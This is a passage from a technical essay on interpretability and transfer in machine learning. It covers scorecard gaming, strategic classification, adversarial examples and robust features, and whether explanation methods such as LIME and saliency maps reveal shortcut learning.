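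The finished model is a scorecard, a table that assigns points to each band. FICO's *An evolution in ML innovations that helps both lenders and consumers*, a 2018 white paper, gives an example with five inputs. A debt ratio of 7–19% earns 50 points, 20–49% earns 45, and 90% or more earns 15. Someone whose credit no lender has checked in six months gets 70 points, and someone with one check gets 60. Real scorecards typically have 12 to 20 inputs, few enough that a person could add up a score by hand, which makes them simulatable in Lipton's terms. They are also decomposable, because every line has a plain meaning.

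Lipton's account of the training method needs a qualification. Hoadley (2000), in *Score Engineered Logistic Regression*, an internal paper from the same company, wrote that the ordinary method had "limited applicability" at the company because it could not enforce the constraints that engineers place on the points. Hoadley built a version that could, and on a fraud dataset with 171 bands it reached an AUC of 0.8257, against 0.8250 for a scorecard trained to maximise the separation between good and bad accounts. The choice of method made little difference to the AUC, and both methods produced a readable table.

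### Gaming a readable weight

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a logistic regression lowers the log odds of repayment by 0.03 for each percentage point of debt ratio. A borrower owes 3,000 on a limit of 10,000, which is a ratio of 30%, and the model predicts a 90% chance of repayment. The borrower then asks the bank for a limit of 15,000 and gets it. The ratio drops to 20%, and the log odds become

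$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.03\times 10=2.197+0.3=2.497,$$

which is a 92.4% chance. Nothing about the borrower has changed. Repaying 1,000 of the debt would have had the same effect on the prediction, and the model cannot distinguish the two.

Lipton pointed out that FICO and the credit bureau Experian both acknowledge such manoeuvres and even publish advice on raising one's score. For example, Experian explains in *Does Requesting a Credit Limit Increase Hurt Your Credit Score?* that the request may lower a score by up to five points at first, but the score may then rise if balances stay low.

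FICO's illustrative scorecard awards points in bands. Ratios of 30% and 20% both earn 45 points, so this borrower would gain nothing by moving from one to the other. A limit of 16,000 would bring the ratio just under 19% and earn 5 more points, but a credit check would lower the score by 10 points until it was six months old. Opening a second bank card is a better trick, because it would add 30 points, minus the same 10 for the credit check. Hoadley's *Liquid Scorecards* (2000) proposed replacing the steps with smooth curves, which would reward smaller adjustments too.

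A scorecard can therefore be transparent and still fail to transfer, as the flu clinic's formula did. The link between debt ratio and repayment weakens if later borrowers lower their ratios without becoming more likely to repay. It is less clear how much such gaming harms real scores. Lipton wrote only that it "may invalidate" their predictive power, and gave no measurement. In data from 2008, FICO still found that people who used more of their card limits were more often seriously late on payments, so gaming had not erased the pattern by then.

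An opaque model might be harder to game, but it can also penalise honest behaviour. When FICO trained thousands of small decision trees on the same data as its scorecards, the AUC rose only from 0.901 to 0.905. In a simulation where people paid off card debt, the trees lowered the scores of 9.2% of records, while the scorecards lowered none. FICO sells scorecards, so it has an interest in this result. It also argues in its white paper that unconstrained models which agree on accepted applicants can disagree greatly about the riskier people whom lenders used to reject. This is a claim about transfer, but the disagreement does not show that a scorecard would be right about those people.

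### A game between the model's owner and the people it classifies

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) formulates gaming as a mathematical problem. It opens with the example that children from homes with many books do better at school. A college could use the number of books to select students, but only until parents learned of the rule and filled their attics with unread books.

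In their game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier $f$, which outputs $1$ for acceptance and $-1$ for rejection. A second player, Contestant, starts with features $x$ and can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. Contestant picks the change

$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{y}\,\big[f(y)-c(x,y)\big].$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected Contestant moves only if the cost is below 2. Jury wants to maximise

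$$\Pr\big[h(x)=f(\Delta(x))\big],$$

where $h(x)$ is the correct decision for the features Contestant started with.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a college wants pupils from homes with more than 50 books, and that each book costs 0.1. If it publishes a cutoff of 51 books, every family with 32 or more will buy enough to pass. If it publishes a cutoff of 70, a family with 51 books will spend 1.9 to pass, but a family with 50 will not, because that would cost 2. The college then sorts every family correctly, but some qualified families have to buy 19 books that go unread.

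Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier when costs have a simple structure like this one. For costs in general, even getting close to the optimum is computationally intractable. They also tried their method on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard linear classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. They simulated the gaming with a formula, so the test gives little evidence of how inventive real spammers would be. Both classifiers were weighted sums with a cut-off and equally easy to read, so the improvement came from anticipating how people would respond.

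### When publishing a model helps

Gaming is a risk of disclosing a model, not a reason to make it opaque. A company can read its own scorecard and still keep it secret. Outsiders can also probe a black box by submitting inputs and watching the decisions. Hardt and colleagues called secrecy "not a robust solution" because of such probing and because details leak.

Secrecy can even make a classifier less accurate. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) discusses the "price of opacity", the difference in prediction error between hiding a rule and publishing it. Publishing the rule can help the decision-maker because it makes people's reactions predictable. If the college kept its bar of 70 secret, a family with 55 books might not know to buy more, and the college would reject a child it wanted. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers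 in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that hiding classifiers can increase the number of mistakes a decision-maker risks making. But full disclosure isn't always best. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study systems that choose both which classifier to use and how much of it to reveal.

In the original game, no change makes Contestant better qualified, but real changes sometimes do improve a person's qualifications. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) gives the examples of coursework that prepares a student for college and financial discipline that makes repayment more likely. A published model can encourage such changes only if some way of improving is more cost-efficient than every way of gaming, a condition that *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) takes from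 earlier work.

The weight on debt ratio fails this condition. A borrower can bring the ratio to 20% by repaying 1,000 or just by phoning to get a higher limit. A lender who reads the weight could notice this and score the amount owed instead, so that a higher limit wouldn't improve the score. That would lose some information, since owing 3,000 on a limit of 3,000 may well be a worse sign than owing it on a limit of 30,000. The lender also sees only the reported figures. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) analyses this situation, in which people both game and improve, and the classifier has to approve the good loans without observing which they did.

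*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) offers a more general remedy by showing that classifiers using causes of the outcome have bounded error as people adapt. An expert can more easily check whether an input is a plausible cause when a model is readable, but a scorecard is just as readable when its inputs are not causes.

### Images altered to fool a classifier

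Lipton's remaining example concerns models that nobody can read. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

To make one, they took an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that produced it:

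$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

Solving this exactly is hard, so a computer finds an approximate answer by adjusting the pixels step by step. The method succeeded on every image tested. It made AlexNet label a range of unrelated pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel.

These changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. Noise so heavy that people could barely read handwritten digits still left 51% of them classified correctly, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. The changes also caused errors in models they were not designed for. In one test, a neural network misclassified 48% of the examples built against a separate linear classifier, but only 5% of images with random noise twice as strong.

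*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stresses that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so the opacity of deep networks can't be the only cause. In the digit experiments, an average distortion of 0.062 completely defeated a linear classifier, and 0.058 did the same to a network with two hidden layers. If a linear model has 784 pixels as inputs and weights that are all 0.1 or −0.1, an attacker can read the weights to see which way to shift each pixel to lower the score. Shifting every pixel by 0.05 in that direction lowers the score by $784\times0.1\times0.05=3.92$. If the score is in log odds, 95% confidence falls to 27%. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.14.

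Adversarial images are still a problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a network that recognises a panda and then misclassifies a copy that looks identical.

### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples exploit real patterns rather than flukes of a network's training images. On their account, these patterns also hold in ordinary test images, but people cannot recognise them.

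They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0$. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

If a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.5 and an attacker can lower it by 0.8, the agreement falls to −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards agreement with the label, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts equally well.

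To test this, the researchers took a training image, such as one of a dog, altered it imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so the labels looked wrong to people. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
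|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. If every dog in training is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will classify real dogs as cats. The new network in the last row scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the invisible alterations, and these must resemble something in genuine cat pictures.

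Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models use such patterns, explanations of the models cannot be "both human-meaningful and faithful". A saliency map that highlights the ears would leave out part of what the network relies on. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge from post-hoc explanations whether a model will transfer.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that non-robust patterns cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples, because Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not use them. The patterns may also mean more to people than Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are entangled with visible features, although others are artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer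 would give to adversarial images, and their accuracy was well above chance for most of the images. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes the non-robust patterns as noise-like and meaningless to humans, even though its title disputes the account.

### Readable gradients

Engineers can discourage a network from using fragile patterns by adversarial training. Instead of minimising the error on each training image, they minimise the error on the worst slightly altered version of it,

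$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ for its error and $\varepsilon$ for the largest alteration allowed.

Adversarial training also changes a network's saliency maps. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with edges and other features that people notice, while those of ordinary networks look much more like noise. The account by Ilyas and colleagues explains the difference. A network that no longer depends on invisible patterns is mostly sensitive to visible ones, so its saliency maps highlight those.

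Later work supports the connection. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (who also wrote "Mythos") found that networks defended by randomised smoothing also have readable gradients. Randomised smoothing is a different defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common answer. Ganz, Kawar and Elad tested the converse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2022). They trained networks directly to have readable gradients, and the networks became more resistant to attack.

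But more robust models are not always more readable. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that gradients best matched a computed stand-in for human perception at an intermediate level of robustness. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims of alignment with human vision rest mostly on researchers looking at pictures, and that a proper test would need human subjects. The gain in interpretability is also limited to post-hoc explanation, since an adversarially trained network has as many parameters as before and nobody can simulate it.

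### Robust networks and new tasks

If adversarial training removes fragile patterns, the resulting networks might also work better in new situations. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). They trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reused them for 12 other image classification tasks. In one version of the experiment, they froze the network and trained only a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer. In the other, they continued training the whole network on images from the new task (fine-tuning).

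| New task | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

Across the 12 tasks, the robust networks matched or beat the ordinary ones, even though they were worse at ImageNet. One design scored 73.7% on ImageNet after ordinary training and 56.8% after adversarial training, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarially trained version scored higher, with 97.3% compared to 96.1%.

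Together with the work on gradients, this hints that readability and transfer have a common cause. A restriction that keeps a network from using fragile patterns could make its gradients easier to read and its internal features more reusable, without either benefit producing the other. However, Salman and colleagues did not test whether networks with more readable gradients transferred better, and they describe the reason for the improvement as an open problem. The advantage was also largest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny, and they suspect that robust features suit coarse images. They picked the best $\varepsilon$ separately for each task, which requires labelled data from that task.

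This is not quite transferability in Lipton's sense either, since both versions of the experiment involve further training on the new task. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several kinds of images and tested them, without fine-tuning, on an unseen kind with the same labels. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the unseen kind in all four benchmarks. On PACS it fell from 80.2% to 75.3%, and on TerraIncognita from 44.1% to 27.5%. A stronger form of adversarial training lowered accuracy further on three of the four.

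The shift doesn't account for all of this loss, because adversarial training also lowered accuracy on familiar kinds of images. On TerraIncognita, accuracy fell by 15 points on familiar kinds and 17 points on unseen kinds. On PACS, it fell by 2 points and 5 points. Resistance to attack did carry over to unseen kinds of images. Under a strong attack, accuracy on those in PACS rose from 0.3% to 56.7%. Fine-tuning may explain the conflict with Salman and colleagues, because it lets a network relearn which of its features matter for the new task. Without fine-tuning, the network has to rely on how much each feature mattered in the old data, which can be misleading even for robust features.

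## Wolves on snow and hospital tags: using explanations to spot shortcuts

A team with no labelled data from a new setting cannot fine-tune a network for it. Before using the network there, the team would at least like to know whether it relies on a spurious correlation (a shortcut). Post-hoc explanations seem suited to this because they are supposed to show what a trained model uses. The best-known evidence that they work comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME.

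### How LIME works

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It needs only a model's outputs, so it works with any classifier. It first divides an input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes thousands of copies of the input, removes random parts from each, and runs the model on them. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the outputs based on which parts are present, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

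Let $x$ be the input, $z$ an altered copy, and $z'$ a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy keeps. If $f$ is the original model and $g$ the linear one, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues ruled out any explanation with more than $K$ parts. Finding the best $K$ parts exactly would take too long, so they picked them with Lasso and then fitted their weights by least squares.

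Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph has two parts, an animal and some snow. The model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.8 if only the snow is visible, 0.2 if only the animal is, and 0.1 if neither is. With $s$ and $a$ equal to 1 when the snow and the animal are present,

$$g=0.1+0.7\,s+0.1\,a$$

fits all four outputs exactly. The snow counts seven times as much as the animal, and with $K=1$ the explanation would highlight only the snow.

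Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to classify a product review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words these models used. But it can only explain a prediction using the parts it divides the input into. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", for example, no single patch of the image explains the label. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's use of randomly altered copies of the input also makes its explanations uncertain.

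### Choosing the classifier that generalises

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish internet discussion group posts about Christianity from those about atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on the test set, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

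The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand. To see which classifier would do better elsewhere, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

| Classifier | Accuracy on discussion-group test set | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the wrong classifier. The researchers then recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Participants saw both classifiers' explanations side by side, with at most six words for each of at most six documents, and chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes. The documents were either a random sample or a set chosen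 to cover as many important words as possible. People chose well in all four conditions, each with 100 participants, and did best with LIME and the chosen documents.

In a further experiment, ten people marked words in LIME's explanations that they thought the original classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked, and showed each new classifier to five more people. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the participants knew these pages existed. The three rounds of cleaning took just under 11 minutes of people's time per classifier.

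This is good evidence, which the pneumonia case could not provide, that people can use an explanation to make a model transfer better. The case was also favourable, because the shortcuts were individual words, LIME's explanations consist of words, and almost anyone can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The wolf experiment tested whether people would notice an image classifier using a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

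The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

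Nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation, probably because the two mistakes suggested it. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change could have come from extra attention. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that in a later study with husky and wolf pictures, people given uninformative explanations became worse at predicting the classifier's decisions, which makes extra attention a less likely cause.

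### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

An engineer may receive a finished network without knowing what might be wrong with it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays but relies on a tag identifying the hospital. They tested whether explanations would reveal such a reliance to someone who did not suspect it.

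They planted three kinds of signal in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds: a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal was tied to one class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the task was to judge a child's stage of development, and the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

To confirm that a network relied on a signal $c$ tied to class $j$, they calculated its spurious score,

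$$\Pr\big[f(x+c)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big],$$

where $x+c$ is the image with the signal added. If a network puts 200 untagged hands in other classes, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

They then compared saliency maps using an index of visual similarity. Two random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. They used the index in three measures:

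- The known-signal measure compares a spurious network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps that spurious and normal networks produce for untagged images. A high score is bad, because someone with only ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps for tagged images. A high score is bad, because a normal network would appear to rely on the tag.

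The table gives the results for hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a black image to the real one, and guided backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient.

| Method | Known signal (tag) | Cause for concern (tag) | False alarm (tag) | Known signal (blur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
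| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

Someone who suspected the tag could look at a tagged image to confirm that a spurious network relied on the tag. The same check could mislead them about a normal network, because its maps also highlighted the tag to some extent. None of the methods revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it.

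Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal either, but their cause-for-concern scores support this less clearly than the paper suggests. For three of the four methods, the scores are below 0.4, so the two networks' maps of ordinary images differed considerably. But an engineer usually has only one network and cannot make that comparison, and a map of a hand without a tag cannot highlight a tag.

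They tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation requires a person to name a concept and collect images that show it. A linear classifier then finds the direction $v$ in the network's internal representation $h$ that separates these images from others, and the method calculates

$$\nabla_h f_k(h)\cdot v,$$

the rate at which the score for class $k$ changes in that direction. When the researchers tested "tag" or "stripe" as a concept, the method detected that the spurious networks relied on it. It did not detect the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, spurious and normal networks looked alike. This method was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. The researchers also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images they tested.

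The remaining method ranks the training images by their influence on the network's error for a test image. When the test image had a tag, a spurious network's top-ranked images included more tagged ones than a normal network's did. To notice this, a user would still have to think of choosing a tagged test image. A common check on such lists counts how many of the top images share the test image's class. Spurious networks did better on this check, so it could make a user more confident in a bad model.

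### Telling people what to look for

For their user study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

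| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People rejected the spurious model only when they had been warned and were given concept activation explanations, and only when the signal was visible. Without a warning, no explanation led people to clearly reject it.

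In the unwarned group, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3. But influential training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much, which looks like general doubt. The medians are also rather noisy, since people who were warned but had no explanation rated the spurious model higher than the normal one.

### Why maps highlight tags that a network ignores

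Guided backpropagation had the highest score for finding a known tag and also the highest false-alarm score. An earlier experiment in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) suggests why. It replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change. The maps from the plain gradient changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map throughout.

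In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so a network could fit them only by memorising. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which looked like a sensible explanation. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. A method that behaves like this will highlight a hospital tag because the tag has sharp edges, whether or not the network uses it.

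A method that fails these tests may not always fail them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the weight-randomisation test depends on the images used, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks designed to control for that dependence.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in methods that many people consider more reliable. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, which made it a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained in the first condition used the shortcut. Their AUC fell from 0.92 on images with the same watermark pattern to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

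The researchers then applied five saliency methods to test images with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its area received about twice the average importance, even in networks trained without watermarks. Its presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. They also reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more.

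These results cast doubt on a well-known use of saliency maps to find a shortcut. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded from a saliency map that a network recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common on the horse pictures, but Clark and colleagues argue that the map might have highlighted it even if the network did not rely on it, so the map alone is weak evidence that the network did. They did not test LIME, which removes parts of an image and measures the effect, so their finding may not apply to it.

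### A machine as the reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that explanations often contain plenty of information about unknown shortcuts. They replaced the human user with a trained classifier. They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in images of simple computer-generated shapes. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train the classifier to judge whether an explanation came from a network that relied on the artifact. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, where guessing would score 0.5.

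The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell\approx 1-D_{JS},$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if spurious and normal networks produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. In practice the classifiers fell short of this ideal, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

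| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

For the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even when given saliency maps of images that had no artifact and belonged to classes the artifact had never marked. People could see nothing suspicious in these maps.

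This is compatible with the results of the user study, because the classifier had information that the participants lacked. Participants saw a model's explanations but had no labelled collection of spurious and normal networks to compare it with. The classifier was trained on 140 networks, half of them known to be spurious, and all the spurious ones relied on the artifact used in the later test, so it was not really detecting an unknown shortcut. To build such a detector for a hospital, a team would have to plant the shortcut it suspected and train many networks with and without it. The approach would be much more useful if a classifier trained on some artifacts could recognise networks that rely on others, but these experiments did not test that.

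### Chest X-rays at a new hospital

A hospital might not need to know which shortcut a network uses, as long as something warns doctors when a particular diagnosis is likely to be wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether saliency maps could provide this warning. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

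They scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. If the chest fills 60% of an image and receives 90% of the importance, the score is $0.9/0.6=1.5$. They compared this score with the network's confidence, which they measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for reporting a finding. The table gives each measure's AUC for telling correct positive findings from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Of the two networks, it covers only the convolutional one.

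| Test site | Concentration on the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding the maps to a confidence-based detector calibrated at the NIH never improved it by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse for this network. At the NIH, once confidence was taken into account, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to rate them as less reliable. In Hanoi they were more often right. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to a different mix of findings at each site. So the relation between a map's concentration and whether the finding is right can also fail to transfer.

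Concentration on the chest is a crude measure because, although it could expose a network that relied on a tag in the corner of the image, false alarms about pneumonia, like correct diagnoses, usually rest on something inside the chest. The researchers also did not show the maps to radiologists, who might have noticed more. The study did find a serious problem without using an explanation method. With thresholds set at the NIH, the same network's detection rate for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to under 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked patients well. The researchers recommend resetting the thresholds on a local sample of labelled X-rays.

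### What the person has to know

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged how much their method depends on its user. They wrote that people's prior knowledge makes it easy to identify the better text classifier from explanations. Before recruiting anyone, they ran simulations in which an imaginary user chose between two models, some of whose inputs were artificial and misleading. They assumed that this user would recognise every artificial input that appeared in an explanation, but real users may lack the knowledge to do so.

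The wolf experiment and the planted signals differ in what people needed to know beforehand. Nobody told the students about snow, but they could see it in the pictures, LIME could highlight it, and they needed to know only that a husky standing on snow is still a husky. With a hospital tag, a user must also think of examining a tagged image, and with a blur, the user may not notice it even when looking at a blurred image. So an explanation can reveal a shortcut that its user had not thought of, if the user looks at the right example and recognises the shortcut as irrelevant.

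Software can automate part of the search. One technique, SpRAy, groups the saliency maps of many images so that recurring strategies stand out. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) credits earlier work of this kind with finding shortcuts that nobody had specified. However, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, found that SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and with data containing very few exceptions to the shortcut. They had better results using explanations to correct a network, which generally improved its generalisation more than other methods did, but most of the methods they compared need labels showing which images contain the shortcut.

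*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method for sound recordings. The method extracts the segments that explain a classifier's decisions, uses language models to describe them, and lists the concepts that recur. A person then decides which of these concepts the classifier should not use.

Once someone has a candidate, they can test it without relying on a saliency map. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text by looking at examples where a cue is present but the correct label is not the one the cue suggests. If $b$ is the cue, $k$ the label it suggests, $y$ the correct label and $\hat{y}$ the prediction, it compares

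$$P(\hat{y}=k\mid b\text{ present},\,y\neq k)$$

with the corresponding rate when the cue is absent. Suppose a classifier labels half of the Christian messages containing "Posting" as atheist, but only 5% of those without it. That would be strong evidence of a shortcut, and the next step is to check it by changing the texts themselves.

Such a test shows that a model relies on a cue, but someone still has to judge whether the cue will hold in the new setting. Clark and colleagues mention chest tubes as a cue that networks use in place of signs of disease. Doctors insert these tubes to treat conditions such as a collapsed lung. A saliency map highlighting the tube would look plausible because the tube is in the chest, where the disease is. But a radiologist would know that patients who have not yet been treated, who most need the diagnosis, have no tube.

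## Domain generalisation and whether interpretable models do better at it

A radiologist who knows that untreated patients have no chest tube supplies information that the training images lack. Data from several hospitals can supply some of that information without anyone examining the model. If tubes are strongly linked to disease at one hospital and less strongly at another, a training algorithm can treat the link as unreliable. This is one idea behind domain generalisation, which means training a model on one or more domains so that it performs well on a domain not included in training. Researchers in this field try to improve transfer and measure it without asking whether anyone understands the model. Their results give a baseline for judging the claim that interpretable models transfer better.

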